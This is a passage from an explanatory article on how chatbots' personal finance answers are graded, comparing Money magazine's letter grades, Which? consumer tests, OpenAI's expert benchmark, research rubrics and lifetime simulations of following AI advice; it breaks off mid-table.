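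David Stein, who hosts the podcast Money for the Rest of Us, asked GPT-5 the car question again in October 2025. It picked the one-year loan and justified that answer when Stein asked about it. It calculated present values and switched to the 20-year loan only after Stein pasted in Smith's objection. The model could do the analysis, but a user would have had to know what was missing to ask for it. Stein also pointed out that lenders don't offer 20-year car loans, because a car loses value faster than the borrower would pay off the debt. The question is a good test of reasoning, but few people will lose money on this exact choice.

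### Letter grades at Money magazine

Five members of Money's staff graded answers that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to 25 questions in June 2025. Gemini averaged 3.18 on a four-point scale and o3 averaged 2.82 (Money, 2025). The magazine rounded these to B+ and B-, which exaggerates the gap because both averages were close to the cut-offs for a plain B.

Under the rubric, an A was for thorough, accurate and precise answers, a C was for useful answers that were somewhat vague or contained minor errors, and an F was for misleading, reckless or irrelevant answers. Nobody gave a D or an F. The magazine acknowledged that the grades were subjective and that graders sometimes differed by two full letters, which means one gave an answer an A and another gave it a C.

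The error rate for these grades can range from zero to 100%, depending on what counts as a pass. If a C is a pass, there are no failures. If a pass requires a B, at least a fifth of the grades are failures, because more than 50 of the 250 grades were A's and, with an overall average of 3.0, there must have been about as many C's. If a pass requires an A from all five graders, every answer fails, because no answer got five A's.

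Many of the graders' complaints were about a lack of depth. On retirement, they wanted more about what makes planning hard, such as how long people live, what health care will cost and whether Social Security benefits might be cut. They also criticised detailed passages for jargon. Kaitlin Mulhere, an editor at Money, concluded that the models were useful for a quick overview of how much to save, but not for personalised advice. The questions contained few personal details and the testers asked no follow-up questions, so the models had little chance to give such advice.

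The graders also seem to have had different readers in mind. Leslie Cook, the real estate editor, read the housing answers as a newcomer would, which is close to the user standard. Cook marked ChatGPT down for not explaining its formulas for what a buyer can afford, and wanted Gemini to include more of those formulas. José Omar Rodríguez compared ChatGPT's advice on raising a credit score fast with what an expert would have included. The advice left out paying bills on time, and ChatGPT never asked why the user was in a hurry. On cryptocurrency, Jordan Chussler accepted the advice to limit it to 1% to 5% of a portfolio, but disagreed with ChatGPT's suggestion to buy fixed amounts at regular intervals. That is a difference of opinion, and another investment editor might have given the suggestion full marks.

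Other faults were plain errors. ChatGPT told student loan borrowers they could still apply for Fresh Start, a federal programme that ended in the autumn of 2024. In another answer, it promised a better credit score within "weeks", which Rodríguez called misleading. The rubric lists misleading advice under F, yet no grader gave either answer less than a C. The graders apparently judged each answer as a whole, so good advice elsewhere could make up for a bad instruction, even though a borrower in default could waste a month looking for Fresh Start.

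### Where incomplete becomes misleading

A middle category shows how many of the answers that fall short are mostly missing something. These made up 29 of the 35 answers that fell short in Vitali and 31 of the 43 in The College Investor, and Saturn's error categories suggest a similar pattern. But the category shows little about how serious the gaps are. Vitali's yellow answers include a list of economic indicators that omitted the money supply, which would hardly affect anyone's finances. They also include an answer about tax refunds in which ChatGPT assumed that the user lived in the United States, and American instructions could be accurate and complete but useless to a taxpayer in Sweden.

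One test is to add the missing fact and check whether the advice still holds. If ChatGPT had added that people who can't save 20% should save what they can, the 50/30/20 rule would still have been reasonable guidance. Adding the rent saved to the home-purchase answer reverses its conclusion, so that answer is wrong rather than incomplete. AARP's IRA example falls in between. With the contribution limit added, the monthly amount still makes sense, but part of it has to go into a different account.

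The test is harder to apply when an answer gives no explicit recommendation. Vitali marked answers on futures, currency and options trading incomplete because they described the risks without figures such as the share of traders who lose money. The word "risky" would keep a cautious reader away, but a reader who already wants to trade might need to see the figure before deciding against it. For that reader, the answer is much closer to the one about when to buy and sell, which Vitali marked wrong.

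## The Which? tests, which add up marks on several criteria

Money's graders gave each answer a single letter. Which?, a British consumer organisation, marks each answer on several qualities and adds up the marks, so an answer can lose marks for one fault and keep the rest. It has published two such tests, one run in September 2025 and one from 2026. The overall scores, which ranged from 55% to 71%, are averages of marks, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the answers were wrong.

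### Fifteen money questions in 2026

For its 2026 test, Which? put 15 questions, all about money, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, and to Google's AI Overviews. Josh Wilson, the data journalist who ran the test, described the method in *Can AI replace financial advice?*, the group's podcast. He chose questions that people often search for and asked each one in a freshly installed browser. Specialists marked the answers in their own fields, such as pensions, giving up to 20 marks for each of five criteria. Wilson's team partly took the criteria from HELM, Stanford University's framework for evaluating language models.

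| Criterion | Gemini | Copilot | AI Overviews | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 66% | 61% | 58% | 58% |
| Honesty | 69% | 69% | 69% | 65% | 69% |
| Relevance and usefulness | 67% | 66% | 64% | 58% | 56% |
| Clarity and context | 70% | 71% | 63% | 66% | 68% |
| Ethical responsibility | 69% | 60% | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Overall | 68% | 66% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

The last criterion, ethical responsibility, accounts for much of the difference between the chatbots' scores. In the 2025 test, Which? defined it as whether an answer puts clear warnings next to its information. If the 2026 test used the same definition, warnings account for half the gap between Gemini and Perplexity, and for nearly all of Gemini's lead over Copilot. Without that criterion, Gemini and Copilot would tie at 68%, and Perplexity would finish slightly ahead of ChatGPT.

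The tools did best on questions that have much the same answer for everyone. The three highest-scoring questions were about paying off debt, the value of the state pension, and equity release, which lets older homeowners take money out of their home without moving. All five tools correctly explained the two main types of equity release and its risks, and Gemini's answer scored 90 out of 100.

Which? also let the tools ask follow-up questions. When the testers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, they were ready to give a salary of £35,000 and a deposit of £10,000. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both figures, while the two Google tools at first asked only about salary. This test is more lenient on short answers than Money's was, because a general reply that ends with the right question can lead to a better answer.

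The worst answers were about information that changes. Asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that doesn't exist and Copilot quoted inaccurate rates. ChatGPT sent someone looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which has closed. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Other answers left things out. Several tools gave investment tips without mentioning that shares are best held for at least five years, which a beginner investing a house deposit would need to know.

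### Forty questions in 2025

The earlier test covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Which? put 40 questions to six tools and marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity and context, usefulness, and ethical responsibility. It doesn't say how many of the questions concerned money, but an even split across the four subjects would give ten.

| Tool | September 2025, all topics | 2026, money only |
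|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% |
| AI Overviews | 70% | 63% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested |

Perplexity's fall from first place to joint last is poor evidence that it got worse, since the questions and some of the criteria had changed. The 2025 ranking may not apply to money questions. According to Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*, AI Overviews beat Gemini on legal and health questions, while Gemini did better on money, as it did again in 2026. Which? also calculated AI Overviews' score of 70% from only the 28 of 40 questions for which Google showed an overview. If Google tends to hold back overviews on harder questions, that score is too high.

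MLex's *Meta AI, ChatGPT among AI chatbots giving risky advice* (2025) called Perplexity's 71% a "reliability score". That name is too narrow, because the total gives a clear layout as much weight as factual accuracy.

### What adding up does to a short answer

A top-line answer does fairly well under this scheme. To illustrate with invented marks, "About 25 times your yearly spending" might get 16 out of 20 for accuracy, 14 for honesty, 12 for relevance, 13 for clarity and context, and 5 for ethical responsibility, because it has no warnings. The total is 60, the same as ChatGPT's average in 2026. Under all-pass scoring, the same answer would fail if the rubric required a warning.

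A single criterion worth 20 marks covers both clarity and context, which can conflict. Wilson told Rowe that it measured how readable and digestible an answer was. That should favour short answers, but AI Overviews scored lowest on it, partly because its answers were often shorter and lacked extras such as tables. Wilson also warned that an answer can become simpler by leaving out something important. Graders could cite the rubric either to reward such an answer for its simplicity or to penalise it for the omission.

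More seriously, marks for presentation can make up for a dangerous mistake. In a 2026 question about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, Which? deliberately didn't say that the user was in the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days. According to Which?, UK insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A traveller who relied on either chatbot's answer might not declare heart treatment from a year ago, and the insurer could then refuse to pay a hospital bill abroad.

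The marks below are for a polished answer containing that mistake and a thin one that only tells the traveller to declare every past condition and ask the insurer if in doubt. The marks are again invented, but a reasonable grader could give them.

| Criterion, out of 20 | Polished, with the wrong period | Correct but thin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | 19 |
| Honesty | 12 | 15 |
| Relevance and usefulness | 13 | 11 |
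| Clarity and context | 18 | 12 |
| Ethical responsibility | 14 | 8 |
| Total | 65 | 65 |

The thin answer would annoy an expert, but a traveller who followed it would be insured. The polished answer gets its extra marks for good layout and general warnings, which don't help someone who has already relied on the wrong period. Requiring at least 10 out of 20 for accuracy would fail the polished answer and pass the thin one.

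Averaging over questions hides such mistakes a second time. If a tool scores 70 on 14 questions and 20 on the fifteenth, its average is still 67.

DIGIT reported that Claude similarly came second, with 72 out of 100, in another test of financial answers, which scored tools on clarity, relevance and accuracy. But when asked about the safest way for a beginner to invest in cryptocurrency, Claude wrongly said that the exchange Binance was registered with the Financial Conduct Authority. Raconteur notes that Binance had to stop regulated activities in the UK in 2021. Looking up a firm on the regulator's register is one of the few checks a beginner can make.

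None of this is a reason to prefer a bare pass or fail. Which? published separate marks for each criterion in 2026, and these are more informative than the total. Perplexity and ChatGPT both scored 60% overall, but Perplexity was stronger on honesty and much weaker on warnings.

### The £25,000 allowance

The best-known question from the 2025 test was "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA, or Individual Savings Account, is a British account with tax-free interest and investment gains. A person can pay in no more than £20,000 per tax year across all their ISAs, so the question has a false premise. In each of the four topic areas, the testers included one question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording.

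ChatGPT and Copilot didn't correct the figure and gave advice on investing the full £25,000. Laughlin reports that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity did correct it, and that Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. Meta AI therefore handled this question better than ChatGPT and Copilot, although it had the lowest overall score.

A reply can fail here without containing a false sentence. Suppose a chatbot writes: "Cash suits money you may need within five years. A low-cost global fund suits money you can leave for longer. You could put £10,000 in a cash ISA and £15,000 in a stocks and shares ISA." The first two sentences are standard guidance. Either payment alone would be legal, and *Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs)*, the government's guide, confirms that savers can split their allowance between accounts. But the two payments total £25,000, which exceeds the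 allowance. A grader has to add the amounts and know the limit to catch the mistake, so one who checked the reply sentence by sentence could easily miss it.

The user might not find out from the bank either. *How to manage ISA subscriptions*, the tax authority's guidance for providers, requires them to stop a customer from paying in more than £20,000 with them, but doesn't require them to check what the customer has paid in elsewhere. If both accounts were with one provider, its systems should block the last £5,000, but if they were with different providers, both payments would go through.

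Still, the mistake usually costs less than the phrase "in breach of HMRC rules" suggests. *How to close, void or repair an ISA* explains that the excess normally comes out of the ISA and loses its tax relief, while the rest of the money can stay. An excess of £5,000 at 4.5% interest earns £225 a year. A basic-rate taxpayer with no other savings income would owe no tax on that, because their first £1,000 of interest is tax-free. A higher-rate taxpayer who had used up their smaller allowance would owe £90. The saver may also have to deal with letters from HMRC, but this is much milder than the American rule in AARP's example, which imposes a penalty of 6% a year on excess IRA contributions.

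So the reply fails the user, though not disastrously, and the mistake was easy to correct. A saver who asked in March could have paid in £20,000 immediately and the other £5,000 after the new tax year began on 6 April.

Some omissions from the same answer would hardly matter. One of the four types of ISA, the innovative finance ISA, is mainly for peer-to-peer loans. A reply that gave the right limit but left out this type would be incomplete, but hardly anyone asking a general question would do anything differently as a result. Which? found an even smaller gap when it tried the government's own chatbot. Asked whether people start paying income tax when they earn £12,570 a year, the chatbot correctly said no but didn't add that tax begins one penny higher. The reviewer thought this could mislead people, though it could not cost them a noticeable amount.

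### The same sum without the false premise

*Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* (Jenkin, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a savings writer at the same organisation asked ChatGPT where to put a £25,000 lump sum, without mentioning an allowance. It suggested £20,000 in a cash ISA and £5,000 in an instant-access account, which is the split the earlier reply should have given. The model had probably changed in the intervening six months, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But it suggests that a tool can give the right limit when nobody has told it a wrong one, and that a test made up only of well-posed questions would miss the errors that arise when users state a wrong limit, as they often do.

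Jenkin's answer had faults of its own. ChatGPT said that the national compensation scheme protects savings up to £85,000, although the limit had risen to £120,000 three months earlier. This error makes no difference to someone with £25,000. ChatGPT also recommended a Chase account paying 4.5% without saying that the rate would fall to 2.25% when a temporary bonus ended. The recommendation contained no false statement, but a saver who left £5,000 there after the bonus expired would earn about £112 a year less than in an account still paying 4.5%. That is more than the higher-rate taxpayer would lose through the ISA mistake.

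Even an answer that gives the correct split will soon have to add a condition. From April 2027, people under 65 will be able to pay only £12,000 a year into cash ISAs, according to NS&I, the government-backed savings bank. Copilot mentioned the coming cut in the 2026 test. An answer to someone planning next year's savings would be materially incomplete without it.

### Paid firms beside the free service

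Another 2025 question asked which tax code the user should be on and how to claim a refund from HMRC. ChatGPT and Perplexity pointed to the free official tool, but they also linked to companies that claim refunds for a fee. Which? has found that these companies typically charge between 25% and 48% of the refund, or £125 to £240 on a refund of £500. Which? says people can claim directly from HMRC for free.

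Here the harm comes from the extra links the tools added. Both answers would pass a rubric that required a link to the official service, even with all-pass scoring, unless the rubric also ruled out the extra links. Under the user standard, the result depends on which link the person clicks, and someone who finds tax confusing may well prefer the company that offers to do everything.

LITRG's *Tax refund company / deed of assignment warning*, from a British group that campaigns on tax for people on low incomes, says many of these companies provide a legitimate service, but that charging a share of the refund can encourage inflated claims. Some people might willingly pay to avoid the paperwork, but to make that choice they need to know the fees and that claiming directly is free. The answer would have been acceptable if it had stated both.

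### How far the scores can be trusted

Google reasonably objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample. Which? doesn't publish the spread of marks, but if a tool's marks varied between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, its average would have a standard error of about 4 points over 15 questions and 2.4 over 40. Gemini's two-point lead over Copilot in 2026 therefore means little, as do the one-point gaps between the top four tools in 2025, though Meta AI's last place is more convincing.

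Asking the same question again can also produce a different answer. Jenkin got different information each time, and OpenAI said that when it tried the 2026 questions with web search switched on, its results differed from the published ones. Wilson replied that even if only one user in 20 got a bad answer, many people could be harmed. That justifies publishing the bad answers, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how common they are. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, asks 22 questions every day for ten weeks and makes consistency one of its criteria. Its questions are mostly about public policy, but the method would suit money questions well.

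OpenAI's latest default model at the time of the 2025 test was GPT-5, and by the second test the company was referring to GPT-5.5. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores reflect what free users saw at the time.

The graders were also experts, while most people who use these tools aren't. An expert sees at once that £25,000 is over the limit and can mark the answer down without being misled by it. Nobody tested what ordinary savers would do after reading the answers. As with Saturn's test, there is no human score for comparison, although the article presents the test as a contest between chatbots and the group's journalists. Which? sells its own money guidance for £49 a year, and Wilson joked to Rowe that perfect scores for the chatbots would have been bad news. The specialists' marks may still be fair.

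## Grading by finance professionals, from OpenAI's benchmark to published rubrics

Which? had its own specialists mark answers. OpenAI used a much larger group, more than 50 finance professionals, to help evaluate the personal finance feature it launched in ChatGPT in May 2026. They graded ChatGPT's answers on a benchmark, a set of test tasks that OpenAI had built for the purpose. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the feature's default model, scored 79 out of 100. GPT-5.5 Pro, which was available only on the ChatGPT Pro plan, scored 82.5.

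OpenAI calls the score "a weighted composite of expert-graded response quality and response accuracy". The announcement leaves out the tasks, the criteria, the weights and the separate marks for quality and accuracy. It also has no figure for how often two professionals agreed on an answer's mark.

The missing weights make a large difference. If accuracy has weight w,

score = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × quality

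With equal weights, a score of 79 could mean an accuracy mark anywhere from 58 to 100. The minimum drops to 30 if accuracy counts for 30% of the total and rises to 70 if it counts for 70%. Readers also can't tell whether the professionals deducted marks for an omission from quality, accuracy or both, so they can't work out how a top-line answer would have scored.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a score on this benchmark for any later model. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) instead reports factual errors on financial, medical and legal prompts. Responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the free model. These reductions are relative to GPT-5.5 Instant's error rate. If that rate was 50%, Sol's was 16%, and if it was 20%, Sol's was about 6%. Luna's 58% failure rate in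 Saturn's test a month later doesn't contradict these results, because it includes omissions.

### What connected accounts change

The finance feature lets American users link their bank, card and investment accounts, which gives ChatGPT access to their balances, transactions and debts. OpenAI compares two answers to a person who wants to save a little more over the next few months. Without the account data, ChatGPT suggests cancelling two or three subscriptions, eating out less and moving money into savings every payday. With the data, which show that the person earns $110,000 and has spent about $1,620 on dining since February, it proposes a monthly cap for each type of spending.

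The first answer is reasonable from a model with no information about the user, but it would be poor from one that could see the transactions, since the person might hardly ever eat out. Some omissions would still be excusable, because linked accounts don't show a loan from the user's parents or the Social Security that a 50-year-old will claim later. ChatGPT would still have to ask about these.

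A specific answer can also contain errors that a general one can't, as OpenAI's example seems to. Its spending figures cover 1 February to 9 May, or 98 days (3.2 months). The table compares the saving from keeping to each cap with the saving stated in ChatGPT's answer.

| | Average monthly spending | Monthly cap | Saving from the cap | Saving in ChatGPT's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | $503 | $450 | $53 | $200 |
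| Shopping | $388 | $300 | $88 | $200 |
| Transport | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries | $667 | $543–$652 | $16–$124 | $125 |
| Subscriptions | not comparable | none | $30 | $30 |
| Total | | | $237–$345 | $705 |

Someone who kept to every cap would save less than half of the amount given in the plan. ChatGPT also recommends an automatic transfer of $500 a month, at least $155 more than the caps would free up. It may have compared the caps with spending in an unusually expensive month, but the answer includes no such explanation. A user who usually ends the month near zero could go overdrawn, though one with money to spare might never notice the shortfall. A grader looking for personal detail would find plenty in this answer, but would have to redo the arithmetic to find the error.

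### Marking accuracy apart from coverage

Published rubrics show more clearly what a grader rewards. In *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains*, Theerthala (2025) trained a small model on answers to 19,000 personal finance questions from Reddit. AI judges then ranked its answers to 504 new questions against those of seven other models, separately for accuracy, plausibility and relevance.

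A judge of accuracy deducts marks only for wrong or harmful guidance, or for a financial concept that doesn't fit the user's situation, and "style, tone, verbosity, and even partial coverage are not penalized." Partial coverage and irrelevant material lower the relevance score instead, and needless length lowers the plausibility score. Padding an answer with warnings could therefore lower two of its three scores, which it could not do under all-pass scoring. Theerthala separates the scores on the grounds that a single score can reward fluent but unsafe answers or "penalize terse yet correct ones".

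The results give some support to this. Poor accuracy and poor reasoning usually occurred together, but relevance was fairly independent of both. An answer could follow the user's constraints closely and still recommend a grant programme that didn't exist. Theerthala's own model ranked fourth of the eight for relevance and did less well on accuracy. (The paper also reports an average of the three scores, which partly hides this.)

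A hypothetical reply shows how much the split matters. Someone has $8,000 in savings at 4%, owes $5,000 on a credit card at 22%, and asks what to do with the savings. The chatbot tells them to pay off the card, because the debt costs 22% a year and the savings earn only 4%. This is good advice and saves about $900 in the first year. If a professional's list has five points (pay off the card, compare the two rates, keep the remaining $3,000 for emergencies, avoid running up the card again, and remember that savings interest is taxable), the reply contains only the first two.

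| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| All-pass scoring on the five points | Fail |
| Coverage alone, as a share of the five points | 40% |
| Accuracy alone, as a share of the statements made | 100% |
| Composite, half accuracy and half coverage | 70% |
| Composite, 80% accuracy and 20% coverage | 88% |

The reply would probably score above 40% under Theerthala's definition of relevance, because it answers the one question this person asked. The judge checks whether an answer covers every part of the user's question and uses the user's figures, and has no expert's list to compare it with.

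Scoring only for accuracy has the opposite weakness to all-pass scoring, because it favours answers that say very little. "Pay your bills on time" would get full marks for accuracy in reply to almost any question about debt, so an accuracy score is only meaningful alongside another score.

Which of the two scores an omission affects also depends on the information available to the model. If a linked account showed a $3,500 tax bill due before the next payday, the user would be $500 short after paying off the card. Failing to mention a reserve would then count as an accuracy error even under Theerthala's lenient rule, because the advice wouldn't fit the user's situation.

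### When a true but general answer loses accuracy marks

*SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts some of the depth expected of an answer as part of accuracy. The benchmark tests chatbots that advise investors in Chinese mutual funds, and an AI judge gives each conversation three scores.

Compliance is pass or fail. A chatbot that guarantees a profit, invents past returns or urges a cautious client to invest borrowed money gets zero for everything. This is as severe as all-pass scoring, but a short answer can pass easily because a chatbot fails only for what it says, not for what it leaves out.

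Accuracy scores run from 0 to 2. For full marks, the advice has to match the facts of the client's account, be soundly reasoned and give steps the client can carry out. An answer that is "broadly reasonable and non-erroneous, but generic" gets 1. If the client asks for a concrete plan and the chatbot only says to stay calm or hold on, with no amounts, timing or limits, the answer typically gets 0, even though it contains nothing false.

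Personalisation is also scored from 0 to 2. To earn full marks, the advice must change in response to at least three kinds of available information, such as the client's attitude to risk, cash and existing holdings. The judge doesn't deduct marks for information that the chatbot never received. That rule seems sensible for ChatGPT's connected accounts too, since answers would need more depth only when the model has access to more information.

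This accuracy rule can be applied to the credit card reply, although the reply isn't investment advice. A grader could give it a 2 because the user could act on it today, or a 1 because it omits how much cash to keep. A reply could therefore score 100% for accuracy under one definition and 50% under another, even if no one disputes any statement in it.

### A different standard for each institution

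Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *FinAutoRubric*, doubt that one list of criteria can serve everyone. They write rubrics for AI systems that do investment research, and argue that "the standard in finance varies by institution". Two firms may ask similar questions but work under different compliance rules and use different data, so each needs its own definition of what is material, what evidence is acceptable and what counts as a risk.

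In their system, experts write general guidance once. For each new question, an AI model researches the right figures and drafts a rubric worth 100 points. A model from another developer checks the sources and calculations, and a program enforces rules such as giving more than half the points to what the question asked for. One question asked for two debt ratios for QVC, the shopping channel. After review, each ratio was worth 30 points instead of 25, and a figure used to calculate them was worth 15 instead of 25. The review also dropped a requirement to take every input from the company's official filings. An analyst would usually do that, but the question hadn't asked for it.

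The argument applies only partly to consumers. A hedge fund and an insurer can reasonably want different research on the same company, but the person with the credit card in our example loses the same $900 whichever firm's chatbot answers. A firm's legal position may limit what its chatbot can say, but it doesn't change what the user needs to know. And if every firm graded its own chatbot by its own standard, consumers couldn't compare a score of 79 from one with an 85 from another to decide which to use.

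### How far graders agree

Gong and colleagues report the most complete figures on agreement. They measure it with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

| Graders compared | Compliance | Accuracy | Personalisation |
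|---|---|---|---|
| The two main human graders | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Two new human graders | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| AI judge and final human marks | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The main graders had practised on trial conversations while the team revised the guidelines, until their marks settled. The two new graders, who had no such practice, still agreed almost perfectly on accuracy but much less on personalisation, so some of the original agreement on personalisation probably came from shared practice. The AI judge, GPT-4o, agreed with people less than they agreed with one another, except on personalisation, where it did about as well as the new graders. High agreement on accuracy shows that people can consistently apply a rule that gives a generic answer 1 out of 2, but it doesn't settle whether the answer deserves that score.

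Theerthala reports agreement only between AI judges, and nobody compared their rankings with a finance professional's. The measure is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two judges put all the answers in the same order and –1 when the orders are opposite. The overall figure was 0.64, which means the judges put roughly 82% of pairs of answers in the same order.

Two rubrics can rank answers in a similar order but give them different marks. Lee and colleagues scored the same answers with their own rubrics and with rubrics that experts had written for three existing benchmarks. Kendall's tau was between 0.51 and 0.68, which means the two kinds of rubric put about 75% to 84% of pairs of answers in the same order. But their marks for a given answer differed by 19 to 22 percentage points on average. Some of these differences will cancel out over many answers.

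How closely judges agree also depends on what a criterion covers. When three AI judges marked six models against Lee and colleagues' rubrics, their scores for numerical answers had a standard deviation of less than 2 points for every model, compared with 4 to 8 points for other factual criteria. It is easier to agree that a ratio is 4.2 than that an explanation is adequate. In a comparison with human experts' marks on ten finance tasks, the rubrics were slightly better than rival methods at predicting which of two answers the experts preferred, but the lead was within the margin of error.

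### Client need, professional duty or habit

A professional can put a point on a list because the client needs it, because the profession's rules require it, or because professionals usually include it. In the credit card example, the emergency reserve is there for the client. A statement that the reply isn't a personal recommendation would be there to satisfy a professional duty. The reminder about tax on savings interest looks more like habit, since it only strengthens the case for paying off the card. These categories overlap because many professional duties were created after clients were harmed without them.

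A blind test by Lee and colleagues gives some evidence of habit. Three analysts from their own team chose between the generated rubric and the expert's for 45 questions. All three usually preferred the generated one, but they differed on when they chose the expert's. Two mostly chose it on a benchmark where the generated rubric also gave marks for inputs and intermediate steps. The third chose it only on a benchmark where the expert had given marks for every step. The analysts do similar work in the same place, so clients' needs and compliance rules probably don't explain the difference. The researchers also found that the expert rubrics in one benchmark list many facts that the question doesn't ask for.

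*FinProBench* (2026) derives its rubrics from work that professionals have delivered. This keeps the rubrics close to real practice, but a finished document doesn't show whether the client or the compliance department needed a given paragraph.

The best evidence on need would be what happens to people who follow the advice. Gong and colleagues tried this with simulated investors, using a simulation tuned to the overall behaviour of 7,199 real users. They ran the same investors through the same market history, from 2021 to early 2026, with different advisers, some of them chatbots and others simple programs that followed fixed rules.

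| Adviser | Quality of advice | Investor outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 81.0 | 64.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 68.2 | 64.1 |
| Fixed rules, fitted to the client | 56.3 | 64.9 |
| Fin-R1, a specialised finance model | 51.0 | 58.7 |
| Fixed rules, the same for everyone | 20.8 | 60.5 |
| Neutral information only | 15.4 | 61.0 |

The quality column combines accuracy and personalisation. DeepSeek V4 scored almost 25 points higher on it than the fixed rules fitted to the client, but the investors it advised did no better. Those advised by Fin-R1 did worse than investors who received only neutral information. DeepSeek still came first overall, but the fitted rules would have won if quality had not counted towards the total. The published scores imply weights of 70% for investor outcomes, 20% for business value and 10% for quality.

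These are simulated people in one country's fund market, and differences of less than a point between the leaders may be noise. But fitting the rules to the client gained about four points over giving everyone the same prudent rules, so some of what professionals ask for appears to matter. The further improvements that the judge rewarded in the chatbots' answers had no visible benefit.

OpenAI has favoured the user standard in another setting. Its August announcement compares two models' replies to someone who wants to cycle to the beach without getting soaked. Only the older model's reply mentioned an official warning about high surf and dangerous currents. OpenAI considers the newer model's reply stronger because it "keeps only the details the rider needs". A lifeguard might well list the surf warning as a required element, but the person had asked about rain. A model with the same preference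 for focused answers could lose marks with finance professionals who expect every caveat.

An experiment with real people could separate the three reasons, need, duty and habit, better than a simulation could. Researchers could include one item from a professional's list in the answers given to a random half of the participants, then see whether the two groups make different decisions. If they do, and the difference saves people money, the item meets a need. To find the items that come from duty, researchers could compare lists from advisers who have similar clients but work under different rules, or ask the same adviser what they would tell a client and what they would tell their sister. Items that vary between advisers under the same rules and change nobody's decision are probably habit.

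OpenAI is unusually well placed to run part of this. With users' permission, it could give some a short savings plan and others a long one, then check their linked accounts three months later to see which group had saved more. So far, it has published only the professionals' score and a comment from a psychologist who tested the feature and got "a realistic monthly plan I could actually follow" for paying off a mortgage.

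## Judging advice by simulating a lifetime of following it

The simulated investors in the fund-market test followed their advisers for about five years. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) simulates whole adult lives. Every year from age 22 to 89, simulated Americans ask a chatbot how much to spend and how to invest, and do exactly what it recommends. The four economists, from MIT and Stanford, judged the advice by how much these people ended up saving, spending and holding in shares, rather than by marking the answers against a list. They compared these results with what real people do and with the best plan according to economic theory.

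GPT-5.2 had to address a person's spending and investments in 200 words or fewer, so most of its answers would probably fail an all-pass rubric like Saturn's. Yet following them would leave most people with larger savings and more diversified investments than they have now.

### From a typed question to a year's saving

The researchers recruited 1,000 American adults through Prolific, an online survey platform. Each wrote three messages to an AI tool: one described their situation, one asked how much to spend over the coming year, and one asked how to divide savings between stocks and safer options. The researchers dropped 33 people who failed Prolific's check for AI-written responses and 15 whose messages strayed from the topics, leaving 952. The three messages together averaged 97 words, and fewer than half of the respondents mentioned a dollar amount.

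Each simulated person starts at 22 with no savings. Every year, they draw the messages of a random respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and the researchers replace the figures with the simulated person's own. One respondent, aged 25, earned about $75,000, had $80,000 saved and wanted to go out more without sacrificing those savings. The simulated person who drew these messages was 26, earned $68,810 and had $24,380 saved. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund of three to six months of essential expenses, automatic investing of 15% to 25% of gross pay, and $300 to $600 a month for a "fun" account.

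A second model, GPT-5 Mini, turned the advice into figures using fixed rules, such as taking the midpoint of a range. It recorded $44,378 of spending, $12,445 for diversified stock funds and $5,400 for safe holdings. Random changes in pay and investment returns then determined the person's finances at 27. At that age the person asked again, in another respondent's words, and GPT-5.2 had no memory of the earlier conversation.

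The translation takes some judgment. The $12,445 is 20% of take-home pay, but GPT-5.2 had said gross pay, which would make it $13,762. The $5,400 could be for the emergency fund, since it is within a few dollars of what this person needs to complete a fund of four and a half months' pay. It could also be for the fun account, since it is exactly 12 payments of $450, the midpoint for that account. If so, GPT-5 Mini counted money meant for enjoyment as savings.

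Choukhmane and colleagues checked how much the translation step matters. When they translated the same advice five times, recommended yearly spending typically varied by $335 (the median standard deviation), compared with $3,220 when they also generated new advice each time. The lifetime patterns hardly changed when they skipped the translation and had GPT-5.2 give the figures itself, with all of the person's balances in the prompt. Occasional misreadings therefore probably don't explain the main results.

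### The theory behind the best plan

The benchmark is a life cycle model, which calculates how a household should save, spend and invest over a lifetime of uncertain income and returns. Its main idea is that an extra dollar is worth more to someone who has little to spend, so people do better if they move money from their rich years to their poor ones, which economists call smoothing consumption.

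Suppose a life has two equally long periods. A person earns $60,000 a year in the first and has a pension of $20,000 a year in the second, and savings earn no interest. The person chooses spending c₁ and c₂ to maximise

u(c₁) + β × u(c₂), where u(c) = c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

β is the weight on future well-being relative to present well-being. γ measures how much the person dislikes uneven or risky spending, and when it equals 1, u(c) becomes the logarithm of c. If β is 1, the best plan is to save $20,000 a year and spend $40,000 in both periods. The table shows how much worse other plans are. A loss of 13% means that the person would be just as well off with steady spending 13% below $40,000.

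| Share of pay saved | Spending while working | Spending in retirement | Loss if γ = 1 | Loss if γ = 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $20,000 | 13% | 41% |
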